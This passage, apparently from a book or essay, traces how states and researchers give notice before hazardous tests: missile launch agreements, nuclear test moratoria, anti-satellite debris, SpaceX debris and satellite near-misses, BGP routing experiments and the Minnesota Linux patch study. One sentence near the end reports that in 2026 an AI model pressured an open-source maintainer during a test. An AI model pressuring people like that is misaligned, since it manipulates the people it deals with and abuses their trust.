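A second US-Russian memorandum, in December 2000, would have required notices before and after most launches. Neither plan took effect. The Bush administration, which took office a month later, prioritised missile defence, and the two governments argued over funding, taxes and liability. Russia also refused to start sending the wider notices while the United States was pursuing missile defences with NATO in Europe. Talks continued under President Obama but made little progress, and the two sides eventually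 abandoned the idea.

Three less ambitious arrangements did come into use: two bilateral agreements and the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code with more than 140 member states.

| Arrangement | Launches covered | When notice is due | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Russian memorandum, 2000 | Ballistic missiles that travel more than 500 km and rise above 500 km; all space launches | 1 to 30 days before a four-day launch window, and again within 48 hours after launch | Never took effect |
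| Hague Code, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space launches | Before launch, with no minimum period | Uneven, and hard to check |
| India-Pakistan, 2005 | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, except those fired from submerged submarines | At least 3 days before a five-day launch window | Each side complains of missing notices |
| Russia-China, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range over 2,000 km fired broadly towards the other country; space launches | 1 to 30 days before launch, and again within 48 hours after it | Confidential; extended to 2030 |

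A Hague Code notice should include the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The members keep the notices confidential. China, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran and Israel have not joined the code.

The United States helped draft the Hague Code but at first sent no notices under it while it waited for the joint centre. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States and others were not doing the same. In May 2010 the United States promised notice of its commercial and NASA space launches and of "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, according to a confidential note reported in The Moscow Times. A senior diplomat then expected Russia to resume. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that it did, or that either country has kept to the code since, because the notices are secret. As in a repeated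 game, Russia withheld its notices because the United States had sent none, and the United States tried to restart the exchange by going first.

India and Pakistan promised to negotiate launch notices at Lahore in February 1999, nine months after both had tested nuclear weapons. Their 2005 agreement requires notice of missile tests and keeps the tests away from the border and the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. Launch sites and flight paths must be at least 40 km from either line, and missiles must land at least 75 km away. These limits are useful because a missile fired close to the border would leave the other side almost no time to check it against a notice.

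Russia wanted an agreement with China because China fires most of its long-range test missiles north or north-east, towards Russian territory. The resulting agreement is unusual in letting each side skip notice for one launch in the first five years and two a year after that. A government can therefore keep its most sensitive tests secret without breaking the agreement. This makes a launch without notice less alarming than it would be under the 1988 agreement, but it also gives the warning crew less reason to feel safe when no notice has arrived.

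### An accident in 2022 and a test in 2024

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 km into Pakistan before it crashed. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. The two countries' 2005 agreement to notify each other of ballistic missile tests does not cover cruise missiles, and India could not have given advance notice of a launch it had not planned.

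Pakistan needed incident notice, and the two armies' directors of military operations had had a hotline since 1971. Alberque and colleagues report that India did not use it and acknowledged the launch only two days later. The missile was in the air for about seven minutes, so a call might not have got through before it landed. India could still have called straight afterwards to say that the launch was an error and that no more missiles were on the way. Instead, Pakistani officers had to work this out for themselves, and some Pakistani leaders still think the launch was deliberate. The agreements played no part in Pakistan's restraint from retaliating.

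On 25 September 2024, China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 km into the South Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. The launch was planned, and China gave some notice. China was outside the Hague Code, had no launch agreement with the United States, and did not have to tell Russia because the missile flew south-east. It nevertheless said it had informed "relevant countries", reportedly the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Japan said at the time that it had received only a warning about falling space debris, which would not have helped a radar crew identify a missile.

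According to Geo News' *China says successfully conducted test missile launch in Pacific Ocean* (2026), the dummy warhead landed near French Polynesia, inside a nuclear-weapon-free zone established by treaty. China may have told France about the launch, but French Polynesia, whose people had lived beside France's nuclear test site for three decades, complained that nobody had told it.

### Nuclear test moratoria

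As far as public evidence shows, the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their halt on nuclear explosions more consistently than states have sent Hague Code notices. In the cost model, however, a mutual halt is harder to sustain than mutual notice.

The halt began as separate promises, as in 1958. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990 and a year later declared a one-year moratorium, which Russia extended. France stopped in April 1992. The United States last tested in September 1992, days before a new law imposed a nine-month halt. The law also stopped Britain, which tested its weapons in Nevada. In July 1993 Clinton extended the American halt on condition that no other country tested. China's test that October could have ended the moratorium for everyone if Clinton had applied his condition strictly, but he kept the American halt in place.

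In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would break its moratorium with up to eight final underground tests in French Polynesia, starting in September. People had almost three months' warning, which they used mainly to protest. New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its 1974 case, but the court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. France stopped after six explosions, the last in January 1996. China carried out its last declared test that July and then announced its own moratorium.

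The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, was meant to turn these promises into law. It bans all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. It also asks members to give voluntary notice, in advance if possible, of any single chemical explosion of 300 tonnes or more, which instruments could mistake for a nuclear test. But the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

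Even so, the treaty's network of about 300 stations has been monitoring for explosions and sampling the air for years. A secret test of any size is therefore risky for a government that wants to appear to be keeping its word. The established nuclear powers also had less to gain from testing by the 1990s. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction.

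States still building their arsenals had more to gain from testing. India tested in May 1998, after hiding its preparations from American satellites, and Pakistan followed within three weeks. Both then declared moratoria, which they have kept. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. It announced six days before its first test that it would conduct one, but gave China only about 20 minutes' notice of the explosion. That notice was enough to prevent a misunderstanding, but it didn't leave time to protect people living near the border.

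On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of unarmed missiles, which the United States was already carrying out regularly. Three days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion. President Putin told Russian officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for nuclear tests. Trump's unclear announcement had thus led Russia to consider ending its own halt to nuclear testing.

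No American nuclear explosion had followed by February 2026. That month Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of having carried out a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020. China denied it. The treaty's monitoring organisation said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. But the network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could miss a smaller one. Under a moratorium without inspections, a government that wants to resume testing can claim that its rivals already have, and the rivals have no agreed way to prove otherwise.

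### What still operates in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not replied to a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits informally, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). Russia then said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did, as Reuters' *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026) reports. But a State Department official quoted in RFE/RL's *New START* denied that the two countries had any informal agreement. Russia's promise is therefore a one-sided, conditional moratorium. Without the treaty's inspections, each country has to judge the other's forces from its own intelligence.

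The launch notices continued under the 1988 agreement, which does not depend on New START. On 5 March 2026 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the agreement was working, according to RIA Novosti's *Соглашение с США об уведомлениях о пусках ракет работает, заявил Рябков* (2026). Alberque and colleagues found no reported interruption since 1988 and note that neither side has accused the other of breaking the agreement. The 1989 agreement on bomber exercises also remains in force.

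Russia has also used this channel to give notice of an attack. In November 2024 it warned the United States shortly before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called the strike a combat test. The warning reduced the risk that American crews would misread the launch but did not protect the people of Dnipro.

China's next Pacific test, on 6 July 2026, renewed the argument over notice. A submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. China had informed Australia, New Zealand, Japan and others only hours earlier, according to *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026). The Chinese ambassador personally called Papua New Guinea's foreign minister. The United States complained that China had left out some of the countries concerned and given the rest at most two hours'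 notice. Two hours may be enough to alert a radar crew if the message goes straight to it. But a fishing boat travelling at 10 knots covers only 20 nautical miles in that time, so its crew would need an earlier navigational warning to be sure of getting clear.

In a statement on 11 August, the United States and 40 other countries, including the Marshall Islands, called for at least 24 hours' notice of all long-range missile and space launches. They wanted each notice to give essentially the same details as the Hague Code requires, and they also called for clear warnings to ships and aircraft (Gokce, 2026, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*).

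China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that his country was not a member of the Hague Code and had given notice as a gesture of goodwill, according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026). Li accused the United States of double standards and said that China had carried out only three intercontinental missile tests. The charge of double standards has some substance, since the American promise of 2010 left room for unannounced launches. The figure of three tests can only be true of flights into the open ocean. In 2021 China tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined, according to a Pentagon report that Alberque and colleagues cite.

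Russia also did not welcome the US proposal for missile launch notices. Its foreign ministry called the proposal unrealistic and muddled, according to Lenta.ru's *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026), and did not consider the appeal addressed to Russia, according to Deita.ru's *Это не про Россию* (2026).

A US-China version of the 1988 agreement would be the most direct remedy, but China has less to gain from one than the Soviet Union had. American test missiles do not fly towards China, so American notices give it little reassurance. American ships and aircraft could also use China's notices to time their arrival and record a test. Experts quoted in Kommersant's *Запускаю без предупреждения* think Washington wants the notices partly for this purpose. China also relies on hiding its mobile missiles and worries that regular notices would reveal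 patterns in how it tests them.

The objection about intelligence is weaker for tests in the Pacific. Before the July launch, a maritime intelligence company had already published images of two Chinese tracking ships in the region, and China routinely publishes danger areas for its missile tests. China already gives some governments a few hours' notice, so moving to 24 hours would reveal only a little more. Alberque and colleagues recommend starting with Pacific tests, in talks that build on the 2024 notice. They expect Russia to reject a three-way agreement that leaves out Britain and France. An American proposal in 2023 for notices among all five recognised nuclear powers had already failed.

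The summits of autumn 2026 addressed crisis communications and nuclear risks, but the leaders announced no commitment to warn each other of launches. In September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 19 November they met Putin in Shenzhen, where the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, Tang (2026) reports in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. Xi also proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

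## Anti-satellite tests and other hazards in orbit, 1967 to 2026

A missile test over the open ocean endangers ships and aircraft for a few hours, but a missile that hits a satellite can scatter fragments that endanger other countries' satellites and astronauts for decades. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has a rule about such experiments, and every nuclear-armed state has joined it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *There's a lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026).

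### The duty to consult

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires each state to act in space with "due regard" to the interests of the others. If a state has reason to believe that an experiment planned by it or its nationals would cause "potentially harmful interference" with other parties' peaceful activities, it must hold "appropriate international consultations" before going ahead. A state that has reason to believe another's experiment would cause such interference may request consultation. Listner links the rule to Project West Ford, which placed a belt of copper needles in orbit.

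The article gives nobody a veto and leaves most of the judgement to the experimenter. It doesn't define harmful interference or specify whom to consult and for how long. The right to request consultation helps only a state that knows about the experiment in advance, and armed forces rarely publish such plans. No state is known to have formally invoked the duty or the right. The nearest case came in February 2008, when an American official said the planned destruction of a satellite fell below the article's threshold, but the United States would still keep other countries informed.

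### Four destroyed satellites

A direct-ascent anti-satellite weapon is a missile that flies up from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and destroys a satellite, usually by ramming it. China, the United States, India and Russia have each used one on a satellite of their own. The table covers each country's most recent case. Tracked debris means pieces big enough for radars to follow, roughly 10 cm or more in low orbits.

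| | Altitude | Tracked debris | How long it lasts | Notice | Who was endangered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | About 860 km | More than 3,500 pieces | Most still in orbit after 18 years | None; China confirmed the test 12 days later | Satellites in busy orbits; space station crews as pieces sink |
| United States, February 2008 | About 240 km | About 175 pieces | Most fell within weeks, the last in 2009 | Public announcement six days ahead; briefings to other governments; warnings to ships and aircraft | Low satellites, mostly for a short time |
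| India, March 2019 | About 300 km | 130 pieces | Last piece fell in June 2022 | Closures of air and sea without a stated purpose | Low satellites; the International Space Station |
| Russia, November 2021 | About 480 km | More than 1,800 pieces | Some still in orbit years later | Airspace warnings only | Crews of two space stations; low satellites |

China's test did by far the most lasting damage. More than 2,500 pieces of debris from it were still in orbit in early 2025, according to *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing by the Secure World Foundation, an American nonprofit that follows space security. On 10 November 2021, almost 15 years after the test, the International Space Station changed its orbit to avoid one of the pieces.

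The United States took more care in 2008, when it shot down a failed spy satellite that was about to fall to Earth with a tank of toxic fuel. Officials said they wanted to burst the tank before it could hurt anyone. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) reports that a team modified three missile-defence interceptors in three months and hit the satellite in a very low orbit to limit the debris. The Navy also waited until the space shuttle Atlantis had landed. The low orbit and the timing protected people in orbit more than the announcement did. Trackers followed a few pieces of debris into 2009, although Asia Times' *US aims to ban anti-satellite missile tests* (2022) reports that all of it fell within 40 days.

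India also chose a low target, and its officials predicted that all the debris would come down within 45 days. The last tracked piece took more than three years because the collision had thrown some fragments up to 1,000 km, as the Secure World Foundation (2025) explains. NASA's administrator said at the time that the risk of a small fragment hitting the space station had risen by 44% over ten days. An American general told senators that the United States had expected the test, partly because of India's airspace closures, but satellite owners could not learn from those closures what debris to expect.

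### The Russian test of 2021

On 15 November 2021 a Russian missile hit Cosmos 1408, a dead Soviet satellite weighing about two tonnes, at an altitude of about 480 km, according to Panda (2021). The International Space Station was orbiting less than 100 km below, with four Americans, two Russians and a German on board.

Mission control woke the crew and told them to close the hatches to the outlying modules, so that a puncture in one would not drain the air from the rest. The station was passing through or near the debris about every 90 minutes. For two of the early passes the crew climbed into their docked spacecraft, a Crew Dragon and a Soyuz, ready to leave for Earth if a fragment crippled the station. NASA later said the test had also threatened the three Chinese astronauts then aboard China's own station.

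U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021), issued the day of the test, reported more than 1,500 tracked pieces of debris and predicted hundreds of thousands of smaller ones. The command expected the debris to stay in orbit for years and perhaps decades, and promised to warn every spacefaring country whose satellites the debris might reach, including Russia. As after Chernobyl, another country had to detect the hazard and work out how far it extended.

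Russia had not warned the United States, its main partner in running the station. The next day Russia's defence ministry confirmed the test and denied that the fragments endangered any station or spacecraft, as Shephard Media's *US, UK condemn Russian anti-satellite missile test* reports. The denial is hard to believe, because Russia's own cosmonauts had just taken shelter, and in June 2022 the station had to move to avoid a piece of Cosmos 1408. The denial also helps Russia under Article IX, because a state that sees no danger has no duty to consult.

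With a day's notice, the crew could have been in their spacecraft when the missile struck. Radar operators need hours to find and chart new fragments, and the crew spent the first of those hours in bed with the hatches open. Even with notice, they would still have had to live near the debris afterwards.

### Why altitude decides how long the danger lasts

A satellite in low orbit moves at more than 7 km a second through a trace of air. The air slows it slightly, so it sinks into thicker air, which slows it more, until it burns up. The time this takes depends mostly on the starting height, because the air thins quickly with height. At average air densities, a light fragment with a tenth of a square metre of frontal area per kilogram would lose about 20 km of height a day at 300 km, about 1 km a day at 480 km, and less than 10 metres a day at 860 km. Denser fragments sink more slowly. An active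 Sun speeds up the descent by heating the upper atmosphere and making it swell.

A fragment that gains speed in a collision moves into an oval orbit that climbs higher on the far side of the Earth but returns to roughly the height of the collision on every lap. After a collision at 300 km, each return takes the fragment through relatively thick air, which is why India's highest fragments lasted about three years instead of decades. After a collision at 860 km, most fragments never get low enough for the air to slow them much.

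A danger area at sea protects ships because they can stay out until the test is over, but a satellite cannot stay out of its own orbit for 20 years. It circles the Earth about 15 times a day and may cross the paths of debris on each lap. Operators can avoid a tracked piece if they receive a warning and their satellite has fuel, but they cannot avoid the smaller pieces because nobody knows where most of them are. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* puts the number of objects in orbit larger than 1 cm, from all sources, at more than 1.2 million. An aluminium ball 1 cm across, hitting a satellite at 10 km a second, carries about as much energy as a one-tonne car at just over 40 km/h.

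Many of the people at risk also launched their satellites years after the test, so no notice could have reached them. In the cost model, notice of a high-altitude test barely lowers the probability of loss. The experimenter can reduce the danger only by choosing a much lower target or not hitting a satellite at all.

### The American commitment and the UN vote

On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The moratorium has no end date and does not depend on what other countries do. It covers little beyond tests that create debris. The United States may still fire such a missile at a simulated target (Carnegie Endowment, 2022), develop these weapons, or use them in a war.

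The United States gave up little by making the promise. It had not hit a satellite since 2008, and SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) describes the announcement as stating an existing unspoken policy. The American armed forces also rely heavily on satellites, and the Pentagon was one of the commitment's earliest supporters.

Canada made the same promise in May 2022. By October 2023, 37 states had made it, including all the members of the European Union (Sooi 2023, *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*). Only one more had joined by January 2025. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites this way, only the United States has made the commitment.

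On 7 December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to pledge not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India and Pakistan abstained. Most of the 155 states in favour have never made the pledge themselves. Sooi found that many developing countries lacked the technical and legal expertise to judge what it would commit them to. Few of them could fire such a missile, so their support matters mainly as pressure on the countries that can.

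### The case against a narrow ban

Russia and Iran objected that the ban would lock in an advantage for countries that had already proved their weapons. This is a better argument for Iran than for Russia, which had destroyed Cosmos 1408 a year before the vote. But governments take the worry seriously enough that the prospect of a ban can encourage tests. In 2010 and 2012 the head of India's defence research agency said that India would prove its weapon by simulation because a real test would create debris. India did test in 2019, and the Secure World Foundation thinks it did so largely so that any future ban would treat it as an established power. India had missed the equivalent cut-off in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

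A Chinese representative whom Sooi interviewed conceded that a country with a proven weapon has no technical reason to test it again. The representative thought such a country might still destroy a satellite as a warning if its security were severely threatened, and saw the ban as an American attempt to take that option away. The representative added that the United States could repeat its 2008 operation and again say it was not a test. The commitment does leave that loophole, because it covers only "testing".

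Russia, China and Iran also criticised the ban because it does not stop anyone from developing, building or using anti-satellite weapons, and Iran added that it has no verification system. Russia and China want a binding treaty against weapons in space, which they first proposed in 2008. The ban also favours countries with missile defences, which can practise on missiles and keep their ability to hit satellites. The Federation of American Scientists explains that interceptors for missiles and for satellites use nearly the same technology, and that satellites are the easier target because their paths are predictable.

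The same overlap supports the main reply, that states give up little by promising not to make debris. Cheating would also be hard, because radars in several countries would soon pick up the fragments. The US State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). A ban on all space weapons would first have to define them. In 2022 a Chinese satellite towed a dead Chinese satellite out of its orbit, and such a machine could presumably also remove another country's satellite. In repeated-game terms, this makes the narrow ban much easier to sustain than a broad treaty.

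The reply is convincing about debris, which endangers astronauts and satellites. But it doesn't address Russian and Chinese fears of American missile defences, and those fears probably influenced their votes more than the resolution's wording did.

### Where the commitment stands in 2026

No country is known to have carried out a destructive direct-ascent test since November 2021, and by early December 2026 the United States had not publicly withdrawn its promise not to conduct such tests. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 catalogued pieces of debris from all four countries' anti-satellite tests, of which 2,773 were still in orbit. Most of those came from China's 2007 test.

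Diplomacy has moved slowly. In 2023 a United Nations committee backed two rival working groups, one on a British proposal for norms of behaviour and one on a Russian proposal for a treaty (United Nations, *Consensus Scuttled in First Committee over Two Competing Draft Resolutions*). A year later the committee voted to replace them with one group that would run until 2028. That group decides by consensus, so Russia, China or the United States can block any recommendation.

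Countries have been testing weapons that the commitment does not cover. The US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* lists probable Russian prototypes of orbiting anti-satellite weapons launched in 2017, 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2025. WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, confirmed for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit, but did not describe them.

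China tested a weapon already in orbit that October. *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the weapon was part of a system for hitting satellites with a missile or other projectile, and that the test left no dangerous debris. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was unaware of any such test, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*. President Trump told reporters on 1 December that the United States also tests weapons in space.

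These tests support the complaint that the ban is narrow. But if the report about debris is right, China tested without creating the hazard the ban is meant to prevent, even though it has never committed to the ban. The Federation of American Scientists suggests extending the ban to every test that creates debris, including tests of weapons in orbit. That extension would matter more if the United States builds Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, which is due to include space-based interceptors.

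### Falling rockets and passing satellites

SpaceX, the American rocket company, lost the upper stage of its Starship rocket on test flights in January and March 2025, and both times debris fell over the Caribbean. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches and manages the country's air traffic, uses two kinds of danger area for such flights. It closes an aircraft hazard area before the launch and announces it in notices to pilots. It activates a debris response area only if the rocket fails and pieces may fall outside the closed area, so aircraft may have only minutes to turn away.

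The second kind depends on quick notice of an incident. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing FAA documents, that controllers in Miami had first heard about the January explosion from pilots who saw the debris, and that SpaceX had not immediately called the official hotline. Three aircraft carrying about 450 people got into difficulty as their fuel ran down while they waited for the airspace to clear. SpaceX called the report misleading. According to the FAA, the March failure disrupted about 240 flights.

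For the next test, in May, the FAA extended the hazard area from 885 to 1,600 nautical miles and required SpaceX to launch outside peak hours. Britain asked the United States to change the launch site or flight path to protect British territories in the Caribbean. The FAA consulted Britain and other governments in the region, then approved the flight along the planned path. As after Castle Bravo, the larger hazard area protected travellers more than people living under the route.

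Satellite operators have more reason to warn each other, because their satellites can collide. They can share ephemerides, files that predict where a satellite will be over the coming days, and agree which satellite will move. But most of this exchange is voluntary, and operators sometimes miss messages. In September 2019 the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite to avoid one from Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the agency's later messages about the rising risk.

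In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites had twice forced its space station to take evasive action that year. China cited Article V of the Outer Space Treaty, which concerns dangers to astronauts, rather than asking for consultation under Article IX. The United States replied that it had seen no significant risk of collision and would have warned China if it had.

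Four years later SpaceX itself complained. Michael Nicolls, a Starlink vice president, wrote that a satellite from a new Chinese launch had passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 km, and that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators of satellites already in orbit. The Chinese launch company, CAS Space, answered that it checks its launch times against known satellites, and that the close approach came almost 48 hours after its rocket had released the payload. Both accounts could be true, because a launch company can choose a safe launch time without anyone being responsible for announcing where the new satellites will go next.

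In January 2026 Nicolls announced that SpaceX would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from roughly 550 km to 480 km during the year. At the lower altitude, a failed satellite that no longer responds to commands will fall out of orbit much sooner, so other operators will have to avoid it for less time.

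## Researchers who experiment on the shared internet, 1988 to 2021

No treaty requires researchers to warn anyone before they experiment on the internet, which consists mostly of privately run networks. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer through security flaws. Morris wanted to demonstrate the flaws without slowing the machines down, so each new copy checked whether the computer already had one. But administrators could have blocked the program by making their machines falsely answer yes, so Morris had it install itself anyway one time in seven. It did this so often that thousands of computers slowed severely or crashed.

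Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the program had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late. A court later sentenced Morris to probation, community service and a fine.

Two months after the worm, the Internet Activities Board's *Ethics and the Internet* (1989) called negligence in internet-wide experiments "both irresponsible and unacceptable". The board, a committee of engineers that guided the network's technical development, could only urge people to follow its advice. Its later *Guidelines for Internet Measurement Activities*, edited by Cerf (1991), gave more specific advice. It said researchers should test thoroughly before going live, alert the network providers concerned, make their plans easy to find, and get explicit permission before placing an undue burden on someone else's computer or network.

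### How networks tell each other where to send traffic

The internet joins tens of thousands of separate networks, which exchange directions for traffic through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A network announces to its neighbours that it can deliver traffic to a certain block of addresses. They pass the announcement on, and it usually spreads around the world within minutes. Neighbouring routers, the machines that direct traffic, exchange these announcements over a session that stays open. If the session closes, each router discards every route it received from the other.

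An announcement can carry extra pieces of information called attributes. Routers pass on some attributes that they don't understand, which lets engineers introduce new features without replacing every router at once. This also carries experimental announcements through the equipment of networks that never agreed to take part. In 2010, routers usually responded to a damaged attribute by closing the session.

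### The experiment of August 2010

Researchers at Duke University were designing a more secure version of BGP that would attach certificates to announcements. They needed to know whether existing routers would pass on the long attributes this would require. They had no network of their own to announce from, so they asked for help from RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia.

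Romijn reports in *RIPE NCC and Duke University BGP Experiment* that RIPE NCC checked Duke's software and passed the announcement through a second program that would have revealed any breach of the protocol. According to Romijn's later presentation, *Incident analysis with RIPE NCC tools*, RIPE NCC expected one of three results: routers would pass the attribute on intact, some networks would remove it, or some would drop the route and traffic would go another way. RIPE NCC did not warn network operators beforehand.

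The announcement went out at 08:41 UTC on 27 August 2010 with a valid 3,000-byte attribute. Some Cisco routers had a bug that corrupted the attribute before they passed it on. Neighbouring routers detected the corruption and closed their sessions with them, so networks whose own routers worked correctly also lost routes. RIPE NCC withdrew the announcement at 09:08.

At the peak, almost 4,500 of the internet's address blocks (1.4%) were unstable, compared with less than 0.1% normally. Romijn estimates that an extra 0.5% of all blocks became completely unreachable for a time. The monitoring firm Renesys counted more than 3,500 unstable blocks in over 60 countries, according to Nextgov's *Researchers knock part of the Internet offline* (2010). These figures are for blocks of addresses, each of which may hold many users or hardly any. A reader commenting on Romijn's article reported that traffic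 at the large London and Amsterdam exchanges had fallen by 10 to 20%, though some of the missing traffic may have taken other routes.

It is unclear whether RIPE NCC cut the experiment short. In a message that day, reproduced in *Did your BGP crash today?* (Mangin, 2010), it said it had stopped the announcement immediately after discovering the trouble. In a later article, it said it had withdrawn the announcement on schedule and discovered the trouble shortly afterwards. If the later account is right, the short planned duration limited the damage without anyone having to notice the problem.

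Cisco published a security advisory the same day. Many engineers blamed Cisco because the announcement had followed the rules, but a Renesys manager told Computerworld that the researchers should have been more careful with a live network, Nextgov reported. In September, RIPE NCC said in *Experimental RIS Announcements* (2010) that it had changed its procedures so that it would announce future experiments of this kind in advance. It also promised fuller impact assessments, enough lead time for operators and more careful handling of any vulnerabilities it found.

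### A second experiment, with notice

On 18 December 2018 Herzberg, Katz-Bassett and colleagues (2018) wrote to the mailing list of NANOG, the North American network operators' group. They wanted to speed up adoption of a system for checking whether a network is entitled to announce an address block. They planned to announce one block with an unassigned attribute, for 15 minutes at a time on certain days from 7 to 22 January. In their message they described the 2010 accident, listed the router software they had tested, gave a contact address and asked how to make the experiment safer. They also promised to stop immediately if anything went wrong.

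Before the first test, only one person replied on the list, thanking the researchers and offering to forward the notice. Operators in Europe and Latin America received copies. On 7 January the first announcement made routers running FRR, a free routing program, close their sessions. The researchers had not tested FRR. They halted the experiment, and by the next day FRR's developers had written a fix.

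The researchers first planned to resume on 16 January, but the engineer Randy Bush objected that FRR's users would not all upgrade within a week. They postponed the next test to 23 January and explained on FRR's mailing list, where Sharp (2019) had described the fault, that this would give users two weeks to upgrade. They sent another reminder the day before the test.

About three hours after that test began, the head of an Australian network company complained on the NANOG list that the experiment had disrupted operators in Asia and Australia who had no idea what was happening. The company had blocked the researchers' whole network and was recommending that others do the same. Within 20 minutes, the researchers cancelled the experiment permanently. Cunha (2019), a member of the team, told FRR's users that there had been "new incident reports". Other operators asked for evidence of serious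 disruption, but the complainant posted none on the list. One engineer said a monitoring service had recorded only a few minor interruptions.

### What a notice achieves when operators don't read it

The December notice could not prevent the first failure, because neither the researchers nor FRR's users knew about the flaw. An operator who read it could at most have had staff ready and known whom to call. The January notices were more useful because they named the faulty software and the fix. But in the discussion that followed, one operator pointed out that most people who run outdated software don't read such lists.

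Emailing a mailing list takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even if few people read the message. But it is a mistake to assume that everyone has been warned. In the cost model, notice and precautions cut the affected party's expected loss from 20 to 5. If only a tenth of those at risk read the notice and act on it, the loss falls only to 18.5. In that case, the experimenter has to make the experiment itself safer.

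Most people who wrote to the list wanted the experiment to continue. They argued that an attacker could send the same announcement without warning, so operators were better off learning about the flaw from researchers. This argument supports fixing the flaw more strongly than it supports triggering it again. After 7 January the researchers knew that some routers would fail. Some of the harm would fall on those operators' customers, who had not chosen the software and had probably not heard of the test. Bush pointed out that small operators have little money and poor equipment, while large ones may test new software for six months or more before installing it. Another engineer supported continuing, but with a couple of months between tests.

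Owen DeLong, a network engineer, proposed a fuller procedure. Researchers would notify operators' groups around the world at least seven days ahead, say which software versions were safe or vulnerable, and staff a telephone line during the test. They would start with 15 minutes and run longer tests only after dealing with any problems. With a telephone line, operators could have reported problems during the January test, which ended long before the complaint reached the list.

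### The Minnesota patches

The next dispute was over an experiment on people. Linux is the free software at the core of most servers and Android phones, and its maintainers review proposed changes, called patches, largely by email. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would catch patches that fixed a small bug but introduced a security flaw. They sent a few patches under false names without telling the maintainers about the test. If a maintainer approved a patch, they planned to reveal the flaw and supply a correct version before anyone added the bad one to Linux.

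A later review by Linux developers found that maintainers had rejected or ignored all the flawed patches. The study still used the maintainers' time and abused their trust. An experiment can affect maintainers even if it doesn't harm their software, as happened in 2026 when an AI model pressured a maintainer during a test.

The researchers said they did not seek ethics approval at the start because they thought they were studying a process rather than people. The university's review board later agreed that the work was not human-subjects research and gave them an exemption letter.

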